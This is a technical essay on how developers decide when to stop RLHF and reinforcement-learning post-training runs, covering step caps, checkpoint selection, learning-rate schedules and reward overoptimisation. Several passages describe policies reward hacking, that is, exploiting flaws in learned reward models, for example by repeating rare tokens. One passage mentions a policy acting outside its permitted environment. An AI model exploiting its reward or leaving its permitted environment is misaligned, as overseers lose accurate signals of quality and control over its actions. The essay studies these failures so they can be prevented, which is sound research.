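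The first stage is supervised fine-tuning over three epochs, or about 7,100 steps. The training loss fell throughout, with a clear drop each time the data repeated. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested it on maths, science and instruction-following benchmarks. These scores flattened within the first epoch, and the team used the checkpoint from step 3,799, in the middle of the plateau, for the next stage. An epoch took about 105 hours on 512 GPUs, so the run continued for roughly six days after that checkpoint.

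The reasoning stage rewarded correct answers to maths, science and puzzle questions. The team tuned it against GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, and used the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems a year, as guardrails. GPQA accuracy rose from 68.2% to 73.5%. The AIME scores fell by 2.8 and 2.6 points, which the team accepted because each drop amounted to less than one problem. Repeated tests of the same starting checkpoint on AIME 2025 had already differed by 4.6 points.

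That decision was reasonable, but it meant these guardrails could detect only large losses. Losses too small to measure at each stage of a long pipeline can add up. Here they apparently did not, since the finished model scored 88.3% and 86.7% on the two editions, close to its scores after the reasoning stage.

In the coding stage, the team rewarded programs that passed all their tests and carried forward the checkpoint with the best score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition programming problems. That checkpoint, from step 33, solved 75.9% of the problems, up from 68.6% at the start of the stage. Each step involved eight gradient steps, so the weights had changed about 260 times by then. The team used the same benchmark to select the checkpoint and measure the gain, so the reported 7.3-point improvement probably includes some luck.

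This stage also shows how a setting can limit what a run achieves. For the first 23 steps, the team capped responses at 64,000 tokens, and between 11% and 28% of responses in each batch hit the cap and contributed nothing to training. The benchmark score had reached 74.5% by step 23. The team then doubled the cap and resumed from the same checkpoint, and both the reward and the benchmark score rose further. If the scores had levelled off under the old cap, that would have been a reason to change the cap and continue the run.

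The instruction-following stage had a step budget. Its reward was based on lists of requirements, some checked by code and others by a language model. The run ended at step 90 while the reward was still rising, and the team kept the last checkpoint. Accuracy on IFBench, a test of whether models follow precise constraints, had risen from 63.8% to 77.8%. More steps might have improved the model further, but the run doesn't show by how much.

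The stage that trained the model to work as a coding agent ended because the team had used the available compute. Each reward required a long session in a sandbox followed by a test suite. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, rose from 65.6% to 67.8% during this stage, but after two more stages the finished model was back at 65.6%. The team did not run the benchmark between those two stages, so it can't tell which one erased the gain.

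### The RLHF stage

The team designed the final stage to make answers concise, helpful and harmless. An open 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and a length penalty lowered positive scores for overlong responses. The team took its 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Every five steps, it measured the reward-model score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. It released the checkpoint from iteration 29.

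Chang and colleagues give no reason for choosing iteration 29, which came early in training. With 768 prompts per batch, the policy had trained on about 22,000 prompts by then, less than a third of one pass through the data. The number may reflect the evaluation schedule. The team evaluated the model every five steps both in this stage and in the stage that trained it to search the web, where the first evaluation came at step 4. If the team counted steps the same way in the RLHF stage, iteration 29 was the sixth evaluation.

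The regular check used Arena-Hard prompts that were new to the policy, but it was weaker than "held-out" suggests because the reward model used to train the policy also scored its responses.

The final evaluation is better evidence, because a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the responses. The win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. The stage clearly helped by this judge's standard, but the published win rates cover only the start of the stage and iteration 29, so they don't show whether iteration 15 would have been as good or iteration 45 better. On creative writing, the finished model still trailed the vendor's own release built on the same base model, which scored 60.3%.

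Other benchmarks more visibly influenced the choice of prompts. Training on the unfiltered version of HH-RLHF made the model worse at coding and instruction following. With prompts from HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The rising reward was a poor sign of overall improvement in that run, and the team changed the data instead of looking for a better place to stop.

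The team put RLHF last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a test suite, and it argues that this order shortens the time the policy is optimized against such a reward. However, order alone does not change how many updates the policy receives against the reward model. Putting RLHF last keeps later stages from building on a policy that RLHF has damaged, but it also leaves no later stage to repair the damage, so the choice of the final checkpoint matters more.

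### A longer run with a larger reward model

Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) runs RLHF directly after supervised fine-tuning because it makes responses less wordy and repetitive, which helps the later maths and coding stages. The RLHF stage took around 800 steps with no KL penalty, and the training recipe specifies that length but no rule for when to stop.

Nvidia made the reward more reliable instead. It used a 72-billion-parameter reward model and reports that larger reward models handle unfamiliar responses better. It drew the prompts from the reward model's preference data because unfamiliar prompts had often made training unstable or collapse. It also left out maths prompts, which had lowered AIME scores by 2% in early experiments. Nvidia's long training run is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that quality peaks later with a larger reward model, but too many other settings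 differ from Rufus-Air's for the comparison to confirm it.

Every benchmark except IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as length limits, improved after this stage. Nvidia partly blames the reward model, which gives higher scores to qualities people like even when they conflict with strict instructions. The next stage trained the model on instruction following, so the order gave Nvidia a chance to correct the drop.

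### How researchers pick a checkpoint

RLHF researchers often save checkpoints at regular intervals and keep the one with the highest reward. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does this with PPO, checking every 200 steps on validation sets, and gives overoptimisation as the reason. The procedure helps only if the validation reward falls before the run ends.

*What should post-training optimize?* (2026) selects checkpoints by their reward on validation prompts. Every 25 steps, the policy generates 32 responses to each of 128 prompts, and the reward model scores them. The researchers average the top ten scores for each prompt and keep the checkpoint with the highest average overall. This suits their aim of training policies whose best response out of many scores well with the reward model. A developer who wants to know whether users would prefer the responses would need a different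 judge.

Validation reward sometimes falls during training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a reward model scored responses for safety. The average score on 40 validation prompts rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150, then fell to 0.817 by step 300. The researchers chose step 150, but they warn that the ranking of checkpoints is uncertain with so few prompts and that 150 steps is not a general rule for how long to train. On separate test prompts in ordinary chat, training had not detectably reduced unsafe responses.

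Developers of the open Olmo models trained them on preference pairs for a single pass and treated the size of the dataset as a setting to tune, because they had found early stopping important. They then compared the candidates on a suite of benchmarks and, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), read outputs in informal "vibe-tests".

### Comparisons from runs with other rewards

Runs that reward correct answers have a clearer measure of success, and their developers explain their choices more often. *Wnuan* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about a company's internal documents and stopped after 327 updates, citing diminishing gains and a limited compute budget. Validation accuracy rose 17 points in the first 100 updates, 2 in the next 100 and 0.6 in the last 127.

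The total reward in that run was less informative than accuracy. It combined accuracy, semantic quality and correct formatting, but accuracy contributed only about half of its increase, and formatting contributed a third. A threshold on the total reward could therefore have ended the run largely because the model had learned to format its answers.

*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about weather, treated the length of the run and the choice of checkpoint as separate decisions. Each run took 44 steps, almost exactly one pass through its 710 questions. The researchers then tested the checkpoints on 125 held-out questions, with four attempts at each. For the next stage, they used step 44 of a run with the smaller model and step 24 of a run with the larger one.

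Developers sometimes conclude afterwards that they trained for too long. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 250-step run on grade-school maths problems and concludes that it should have ended sooner. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 94.6% in the first 100 steps, but the remaining 150 raised it only to 94.9%, a gain of about three questions on a 1,319-question test.

### What the reports disclose

The table first lists runs with a preference reward, then the comparisons. Each episode count is the published batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

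| Run | Date | Reward | Length | Stopping rule | Choice of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Preference reward model | 500 batches, 256,000 episodes | Fixed number of episodes | Not stated |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | 200–400 iterations, about 100,000–200,000 episodes | Early stopping on held-out prompts, measure not stated | Reward-model score, then human evaluation of major versions |
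| *Nemotron-Cascade*, RLHF stage | 2025 | 72-billion-parameter reward model | About 800 steps, 820,000 episodes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rufus-Air, RLHF stage | 2026 | 8-billion-parameter reward model, length penalty | About 110,000 episodes up to iteration 29 | Not stated | Iteration 29, reason not stated |
| Rufus-Air, instruction following | 2026 | Code checks and a model as judge | 90 steps | Step budget | Last checkpoint |
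| Rufus-Air, coding | 2026 | Program tests | At least 34 steps | Not stated | Benchmark peak, step 33 |
| *Wnuan* | 2026 | Accuracy, semantic quality, format | 327 updates | Diminishing gains and compute budget | Last checkpoint |
| *Zephyrus-R1*, first stage | 2026 | Accuracy | 44 steps | Fixed number of steps | Test on 125 held-out questions |

Even the four RLHF runs are hard to compare by length, because counting episodes ranks them differently from counting weight updates. Nemotron-Cascade used more than seven times as many episodes as Rufus-Air. InstructGPT had 4,000 weight updates and Llama 2 between 1,600 and 3,200, compared with about 800 for Nemotron-Cascade and about 60 for Rufus-Air. Neither count determines how far a policy moved, which also depends on the learning rate, the reward and any KL penalty, so a step count from one of these reports is of little use without the other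 settings.

### What a fine-tuning service offers

Many teams train through a commercial service that offers a ready-made stopping rule. Together AI, for example, offers early stopping based on validation loss. The customer supplies a validation file and sets the number of evaluations and the patience, which is how many evaluations in a row can pass without improvement. When the job reaches that limit, the service stops it, makes the best checkpoint the final model and refunds the unused steps.

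In an example from the service's documentation, a customer requests five epochs, or 120 steps, with a patience of two evaluations. The loss is lowest at step 48. The next two evaluations show no improvement, so the job stops at step 72. The customer receives the model from step 48 and a refund for the 48 steps that were not run, but not for the 24 steps needed to confirm the plateau. The requested number of epochs therefore limits both the number of steps and the cost of training.

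This is close to Prechelt's procedure. Together AI offers it for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which both have a loss the service can compute on held-out examples. RLHF with a separate reward model has no equivalent loss.

Even where the feature works, the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the one people prefer. OpenAI's supervised models kept improving in human ratings long after their validation loss showed overfitting, so this rule would probably have stopped training too soon. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between loss and win rate among models of the same size. The service's rule is a sensible way to avoid paying for useless steps, but a customer who cares about helpfulness should also compare several checkpoints on real prompts.

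### Closed laboratories and safety halts

Closed laboratories publish very little about their stopping rules. Their system cards mainly cover test results and safeguards, and rarely disclose how long the reinforcement learning ran, what ended it or how many checkpoints the developer compared. OpenAI's 2022 paper is unusually specific for a closed laboratory, but it gives only a number for its stopping rule. Outsiders cannot tell whether these companies use better rules than those in the table or the same rules with larger budgets.

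A developer may also halt a run for safety, for example because the policy has started to act outside its permitted environment. Since such a halt does not depend on the policy's measured quality, it can come well before or long after the best checkpoint, so the developer still has to decide whether to resume the run and which version, if any, to release.

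## When does a fixed maximum number of steps work, and when does it fail?

A step cap works best when a team has already watched runs with nearly the same settings, or when it has no quality measure it trusts and wants to limit the damage. A cap taken from a different setup is unreliable, because almost every other setting affects how much the policy changes in one step.

### What a cap offers

A cap on steps lets a team budget GPU time before the run starts. *Olmo 3* reports an average of 1,000 seconds per step in one of its main reinforcement-learning runs, which it calls broadly representative. The pace depended entirely on how fast the policy generated responses. At that rate, 500 steps take just under six days. The team can reserve GPUs for that period, which it couldn't do if the run ended only when helpfulness levelled off.

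Caps also make experiments comparable. The Olmo team chose its training data partly by running reinforcement learning on one dataset at a time and following the benchmark scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. According to the model card for *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*, the research group AIML-TUDA trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model for about 1,850 further steps without changing the recipe. The result serves as a control for OlmoLogic, another model with the same amount of training, to help tell whether OlmoLogic's gains came from its recipe or just from more steps.

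A third advantage of a fixed cap is that the team doesn't have to choose a checkpoint by its benchmark score. Testing 20 checkpoints and keeping the best one partly selects for luck, as probably happened in Rufus-Air's coding stage. Setting the cap beforehand and sticking to it avoids this, unless the cap itself came from a long series of earlier runs tuned on the same benchmark.

A cap has these advantages whether or not the policy is improving. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent whose entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, collapsed at step 30, and another run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Both runs used automatically checkable rewards. A cap alone would have let each continue to its planned end, so a team that relies on one still has to watch for breakdowns.

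### Schedules that need to know the end

Some training settings require a planned length. The learning rate controls how far the weights move in one update, and many recipes lower it during the run so that the weights settle instead of jumping about with each random batch. A linear schedule lowers it in a straight line, usually to zero at the last planned step $T$:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

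*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier generation of Olmo models, lists a linear schedule for its PPO runs, which used checkable rewards.

With such a schedule, the cap affects every step, not just the last one. At step 500, the learning rate is half its initial value if $T$ is 1,000, but three quarters of it if $T$ is 2,000. The learning rate summed over the first $t$ steps is about $\eta_0(t - t^2/2T)$, so by step 500 this total is 17% higher in the 2,000-step run. For the same reason, the midpoint of a 1,000-step run is not a substitute for the end of a 500-step run. Its summed learning rate is 50% higher, and its weights have not yet settled.

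Changing the planned length of a run midway can be harmless or disruptive, depending on the shape of the learning-rate schedule. The Olmo team did it twice in pretraining, the stage before fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it stretched the second half of a 5-trillion-token schedule to reach 5.93 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it stopped a 5.93-trillion-token schedule at 5.5 trillion. The early stop left the final learning rate only 3.5% above the planned value, because the schedule followed a cosine curve, which is almost flat near the end. Stopping a linear schedule halfway leaves the learning rate at half its peak. Continuing after a linear schedule has reached zero requires raising the learning rate again, which in effect starts a new run.

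With a constant learning rate, every checkpoint is also the end of a shorter run, so the team can decide later how long to train.

### DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps

InstructGPT's cap was published without an explanation. DeepSeek did explain its cap on training with a preference reward, which is the best documented of its kind. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models. The first, R1-Zero, learned only from checkable rewards, such as whether a maths answer matched the reference or a program passed its tests. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps and avoided learned reward models because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning.

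DeepSeek also wanted the second model, R1, to be helpful and harmless, which no program can check. For the first 1,300 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement-learning stage, the reward came from the automatic checks and a term for staying in one language. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with the preference reward "may lead to reward hacking", meaning that the policy scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward.

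DeepSeek collected preferences from its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of from people. The model compared two responses to the same request four times, in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts. It kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the data so that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, which removes length bias, one of the easiest flaws to exploit. The helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 of these pairs, and a separate safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. DeepSeek took more care over this reward than many teams do, but still limited how long the policy trained against it.

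The 400-step cap allowed relatively few responses. DeepSeek mostly kept the settings from the first reinforcement-learning stage, where each step used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 prompts. At that size, 400 steps cover 204,800 responses, fewer than InstructGPT's 256,000, and only the responses to general prompts received a preference score.

DeepSeek also used a KL penalty, but it would have been a poor substitute for the cap. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy, which reset the measured distance to zero. Such a penalty slows the policy's drift without limiting how far it eventually moves from its starting point. If the last stage kept this setting, the cap on steps was what limited the total drift.

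An appendix to the paper plots a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. DeepSeek wanted to avoid such declines, which it attributed to biases in the reward model that let a policy earn high scores for responses people would not prefer. The plot is direct evidence that a learned reward can rise while a policy loses ability. It is weaker evidence about helpfulness, because the reward model was not meant to measure programming skill. The responses could have become more helpful to most users while the coding got worse, in which case the right stopping point would depend on how much coding ability the developer was willing to lose.

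The released model shows no such loss. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029 over the final stage. Its win rate rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges open-ended answers. These comparisons cover all 1,700 steps, but most of the preference gain probably came from the last 400, since DeepSeek had found that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks did little for these benchmarks. The Arena-Hard result also somewhat overstates the method's benefit. DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the reward model had learned to predict the kind of verdicts the benchmark's judge gives.

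The R1 results therefore support a short stretch of preference training, but not 400 steps in particular. The gains show that 400 steps were enough to be useful, and the coding result shows that they did no severe damage, but neither shows whether 200 or 600 would have been better. DeepSeek is no more specific about its general approach. Where no reliable reward exists, it relies on supervised data from human annotators and runs reinforcement learning only "for hundreds of steps".

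### What one step does

Another team that copied the 400 steps could easily change its policy much more or much less than DeepSeek did, most obviously by using a different learning rate. Doubling the learning rate roughly doubles how far the weights move per step, so 400 steps at twice DeepSeek's rate of 0.000003 would take the policy about as far as 800 steps at the original rate.

The same step cap can be too long for small batches and too short for large ones. An update based on more responses is less noisy, so more of the change it makes to the model raises the reward. *BroRL* (2025), which used checkable rewards, continued training a model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps. With 16 responses per prompt, as before, the model's scores stagnated and then fell over about 134 hours. With 512 responses per prompt, the model had passed the other run's final scores in maths, coding and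 general reasoning after 98 hours. It also took fewer steps to do so, although each step made the same number of weight updates in both runs.

Less noisy updates make each step better, but with a learned reward they also lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors sooner. A team that increases the batch size and keeps its old step limit may therefore pass the peak, even though the reward hasn't changed.

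The scale of the reward also matters, but how much depends on the algorithm. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward for all responses to the same prompt from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages a response. Because of the division, doubling every reward leaves the advantage unchanged. *Olmo 3* leaves out the division, so doubling every reward doubles the advantage.

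The effect of a step can even change within a run. With pass-or-fail rewards, a prompt on which every response passes contributes nothing, and such prompts become more common as the policy improves. Step 1,000 therefore uses less data than step 100 unless the software replaces those prompts, as Olmo's does. A learned reward has the opposite problem under DeepSeek's formula. Its scores rarely tie exactly, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns tiny differences between near-identical responses into full-sized advantages. The policy can therefore keep changing quickly even when the reward model's scores barely separate better responses from worse ones.

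A KL penalty also makes the step count harder to interpret, because it pulls the policy back more strongly the further it moves from its starting point. Late steps therefore add less distance than early ones.

### The cost of a wrong cap

Gao and colleagues' law, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$ with $d$ the square root of the KL distance, gives an estimate of how much a wrong cap costs. Its peak is at $d^* = \exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$, with height $R^* = \beta d^*$. Suppose that the run stops at $x$ times the best distance, so that $d = x\,d^*$. Since $\log d = \log x + \alpha/\beta - 1$,

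$$R = x\,d^*\big(\alpha - \beta\log x - \alpha + \beta\big) = \beta d^*\,x(1 - \ln x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{R}{R^*} = x(1 - \ln x).$$

Both coefficients cancel. Without a KL penalty, $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so $x$ is also the ratio of the cap to the best number of steps.

| Cap, relative to the best number of steps | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% |
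| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 97% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

A fixed cap still works fairly well when the estimate of $\beta$ is moderately wrong. In the earlier example, 20% errors in $\beta$ moved the best KL distance a long way, but a team that set its cap for $\beta = 0.10$ would still keep 82% of the available gain if the true value were 0.12, and 83% if it were 0.08.

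Running far too many steps is much worse than running far too few. Doubling the best number of steps loses 39% of the gain, while halving it loses 15%. A team that is unsure should therefore set its cap below its best guess. Suppose the guess is 600 steps, but the true optimum is equally likely to be 300 or 1,200. A cap of 600 keeps 73% of the peak gain on average, while a cap of about 400 keeps 82%, the highest average possible.

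These figures assume, among other things, that the law holds for the reward model in question. Gao and colleagues fitted it to synthetic gold scores, not human judgements, and they doubted the formula for very short distances, so the first row of the table is the least reliable. With a KL penalty, distance grows more slowly than the number of steps, so a cap set too late does less harm than the table suggests. A falling learning rate has a similar effect. If the rate falls linearly to zero exactly at the peak and distance is proportional to the cumulative learning rate, a run stopped halfway has already covered three quarters of the distance and keeps 97% of the gain, instead of 85% at a constant rate.

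The table also assumes that the team ships the last checkpoint. If a team saves its checkpoints and can reliably measure their quality, setting the cap too low is a more serious error than setting it too high. Erring low makes sense mainly when, as in DeepSeek's case, nobody can reliably choose among the checkpoints afterwards.

### Stopping too soon

The clearest examples of runs that ended too early come from checkable rewards, where more training is less likely to backfire. One is the original five-day run behind the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think, which lost at least a day to technical faults. The team later extended it by 21 days on 224 GPUs, making more passes over the same prompts. The Allen Institute's announcement, *Olmo 3*, reports that the extension brought gains of more than 5 points on the maths competition AIME, more than 4 each on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and IFEval,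 and more than 20 on IFBench.

At \$2 per GPU-hour, the rate the team uses in its own estimates, the extension cost about \$226,000. The original length was reasonable for meeting a release date, but the model could still have improved a lot with more training.

About a fifth of the prompts in this run were general chat without checkable answers, and a language model scored those responses. The announced gains are in maths, reasoning, instruction following and coding, which all have checkable answers. They don't show that the judge's score remained a good guide to chat quality for 21 more days, so they are a weak argument for lengthening an RLHF run. The smaller model's results are also more modest. AIML-TUDA reports that its 1,850 extra steps improved instruction following and safety while reasoning held steady.

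A step cap can also end a run on a plateau that changing another setting would have overcome. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit on response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, and both accuracy and response length jumped. A cap of 8,000 steps would have ended the run just before this, and nothing in the training curve up to then suggested the jump. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), accuracy became hard to improve after several hundred steps. The researchers had kept their runs that short because of their budget, and they acknowledge that more steps may have been needed to get past the bottleneck, so the runs don't show whether the model had reached its limit.

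The same uncertainty calls for more caution with a preference reward. Extending a run that has plateaued on a checkable reward mostly risks wasting money, although BroRL's small-batch run got worse. In RLHF, extending the run can also worsen overoptimisation.

### Comparing runs at the same step

Comparing policies after the same number of steps can give the wrong answer when one learns more slowly than another. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied how well earlier training protects a model's rules against later reinforcement learning. They trained several models to follow a written set of rules, then trained these models and an untreated one with a reward for breaking one of the rules. A language model served as the judge. After 60 steps, the models with the earlier training broke the rule clearly less often than the untreated one. By 120 steps, the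 gap had largely closed.

If the researchers had stopped at 60 steps, they could have concluded that the earlier training protects the rule. The second measurement showed that it mostly delays the change. In a variant that also rewarded the models for following their rules on some prompts, they still broke the rule less often at 120 steps, and only a longer run would show whether that difference lasts.

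A comparison of two reward models can mislead in the same way. Suppose that training against reward model A reaches its best true quality at step 200, while training against B peaks at step 600 and 20% higher. Under Gao's law with no KL penalty, B's policy has only 84% of A's peak gain at step 200, so a team with a 200-step cap picks A and misses the better result. A team with a 600-step cap picks B but overestimates B's advantage, because A's policy has trained for too long and is now worse than the starting model. Plotting true quality against steps for both runs, or comparing each run's best checkpoint, would show that B is better by 20%.

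## Can the training reward itself say when to stop?

Developers can't tell when to stop from the proxy reward alone. A reward threshold becomes useful once someone has measured how true quality changes as the reward rises, but it works only while the policy keeps earning its reward in roughly the same way.

### Anchoring the score

A rule such as "stop when the average reward reaches 4" means little by itself, because reward-model scores have no natural zero. The zero can differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for cooking questions and 2 to every score for legal ones would leave the reward model's training loss unchanged, so the average reward can shift simply because the mix of prompts has changed. A retrained reward model may also have a different zero, so a threshold chosen for the old model can't be assumed to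 suit the new one.

Developers can solve this by measuring reward relative to a baseline. One option is the starting model's average score on a fixed set of prompts, which makes the threshold a gain, such as 2 points above the start. Another is the score of a reference response to each prompt. Subtracting that score cancels any constant attached to the prompt, and the difference can be converted into a probability. Under the logistic model that developers use to train reward models, annotators have a predicted 73% chance of preferring a response that scores 1 point above the reference, and an 88% chance if it scores 2 points above.

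An average margin can still mislead. If a policy beats the reference by 4 points on half the prompts and loses by 2 on the other half, its average margin is 1, the same as for a policy that wins by 1 point everywhere, but its predicted win rate is 55% instead of 73%. A threshold on the predicted win rate would separate the two policies. It would still be subject to errors in the reward model's predictions, because an anchor corrects only the scale.

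### If the errors were random

Suppose that each response's score is its true reward $X$ plus an error $Z$, and that the two are independent across the starting model's responses. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies each response's probability by

$$e^{(X+Z)/\beta} = e^{X/\beta}\,e^{Z/\beta}.$$

Because $X$ and $Z$ are independent, the two factors act separately, and the true reward improves exactly as it would if the scores had no errors. If both are normally distributed, the average of $X$ rises by $\mathrm{Var}(X)/\beta$ and the average of $Z$ by $\mathrm{Var}(Z)/\beta$. The proxy reward rises by the sum, so

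$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, training with a penalty of $\beta = 1/2$ raises the true reward by 2, the error by 1 and the proxy reward by 3. A developer who wanted a true gain of 2 could therefore set the threshold 3 points above the starting model's average proxy reward. The true reward's share of the proxy gain, here two thirds, is also the slope of the line that best predicts true reward from the proxy, so people could estimate it by scoring a sample of the starting model's responses.

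In this model, though, stopping early never improves quality, although more training may not be worth its cost. As the penalty weakens, the average of $X$ rises at a rate equal to its current variance (per unit of $1/\beta$), which can't be negative. This holds for independent errors of any shape, as long as the optimum exists.

### Errors that grow with training

If $X$ and $Z$ are related, the rate becomes

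$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[X]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Cov}(X,Z),$$

with both terms measured on the responses the policy currently writes. True quality falls once the covariance is negative enough to outweigh the variance, which happens when the responses with the most inflated scores are also among the worst.

The earlier example shows this change if the good answer A has a true reward of 1 and the bad answers B and C have 0. At $\beta = 1$ the variance is 0.22 and the covariance is −0.19, so quality is still rising, but barely. At $\beta = 1/2$ they are 0.25 and −0.66, and quality is falling because the policy now often writes the overrated answer C.

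Reward models do make errors of this kind. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because an accident of reward-model training made those tokens raise the score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured a broader version of the problem by testing how often a proxy reward model agreed with a gold model about whether the policy's response was better than the starting model's. In three PPO runs, the two agreed on 72% to 76% of pairs when the responses used only tokens that were plausible given the reward model's training data. For other responses they agreed on only 58% to 62%, and the policy wrote more such responses as training went on.

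None of this is visible in the proxy reward. Along the path of KL-penalised optima, the proxy reward rises with $1/\beta$ at a rate equal to its own variance, and each extra nat of KL distance adds exactly $\beta$ to it, however the true reward changes. Real runs follow that path only roughly, but this explains why neither the level nor the slope of the proxy reward can reveal the peak in true reward, and why finding it requires separate information about true quality.

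### Measuring where quality peaks

One way to set a stopping point from the training reward is to find the reward level at which quality starts to fall, then train later policies to stay at that level. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this level the *proxy point*. The paper studies rewards made of several components. Ordinary early stopping is awkward for these rewards because one component may have passed its proxy point while another is still well below its own.

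In the experiments, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote the next line of everyday conversations. One component of the reward, METEOR, measured how closely the words and phrasing matched the real next line. The other, the intent score, checked whether a classifier put both lines in the same category, such as a question or a piece of information. The average of six other text measures, three of overlap and three of diversity, served as a proxy for true quality.

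The team picked these measures because they produced a rise and fall with both rewards, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiments therefore test whether the method works when a peak exists. They don't show how often RLHF runs have peaks or how sharp those peaks are.

To find the proxy points, the team first trained policies on each component alone, with five random seeds and no KL penalty, and plotted quality against the reward. Then they plotted the measurements from all ten runs with one component on each axis, fitted a surface to the quality scores and took its highest point, which was at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23.

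This joint peak differed from the two separate ones. The team attributes the shift to correlation between the components, since raising one also changes the other. Policies trained to the joint peak also did better than policies trained to the separate peaks. A developer who measures a threshold for a helpfulness reward and later adds a conciseness reward should therefore measure the threshold again.

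### Holding the reward in place

Once they had the thresholds, Moskovitz and colleagues kept training but changed the objective. In their best method, the policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while each component's average reward equals its threshold $\theta_i$. The training program maximises

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \sum_i \mu_i\big(\mathbb{E}[r_i] - \theta_i\big)$$

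over the policy and adjusts the weights $\mu_i$, called *Lagrange multipliers*, as it goes. If a component is below its threshold, the program raises its weight. If the component is above, the program lowers the weight, below zero if necessary, so that training pushes the reward back down.

In a second method the weights can't become negative, so training stops rewarding a component that has reached its threshold but can't penalize it for going further. The intent score drifted past its proxy point under this method, which may explain the slightly lower final quality.

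Both methods beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the team had tuned those weights over ten runs. Holding the reward also made run length matter less. When the team trained for three times as long as planned, the best method stayed more stable than PPO. But in one of its three long runs, the method could no longer control the METEOR score after about twice the planned length, and quality dropped too. The developer therefore still has to choose when to stop and check the model saved at that point.

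The level of the threshold also matters. With thresholds 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With thresholds 10% too high, the policy overoptimised and did worse. These were large errors, because 10% of 0.48 is about 0.05 and the intent score ranged only from roughly 0.44 to 0.50 in the plotted single-reward runs. The test therefore shows that large errors are harmful but provides little evidence about small ones. A learned reward model has an arbitrary zero, so "10% too high" has no meaning for it until someone chooses a reference point.

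With a single reward, the exact solution is a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\mu\, r(x,y))$, which is also the optimum of the ordinary KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/\mu$. Setting a threshold and setting a penalty strength therefore select from the same set of policies. A threshold lets a developer choose the reward level directly. It is more useful when the reward has several components, because solving the optimisation problem also determines their weights.

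### The price in quality measurements

The ten runs used to find the proxy points had 20 quality measurements each, 200 in total. The fitted surface kept its basic shape with only five per run, or 50 in total. These measurements were easy to collect in the experiment because a program calculated them. If people judged the responses instead, and each measurement took 500 judgements (an invented but modest figure), 50 measurements would require 25,000 judgements and 200 would require 100,000.

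A developer who had paid for all those judgements could release the best checkpoint already measured. Finding a threshold makes more sense when a team can reuse it in later runs with the same reward model and similar prompts.

The team also tried to find the thresholds during a single run. The program starts with three pairs of thresholds close to the starting model's own scores, trains the policy towards each pair and measures the policy's quality at that point. It then uses Nelder–Mead, a standard search procedure, to replace the worst pair with its reflection across the other two, and continues. Training towards any one pair may take no more than an eighth of the run.

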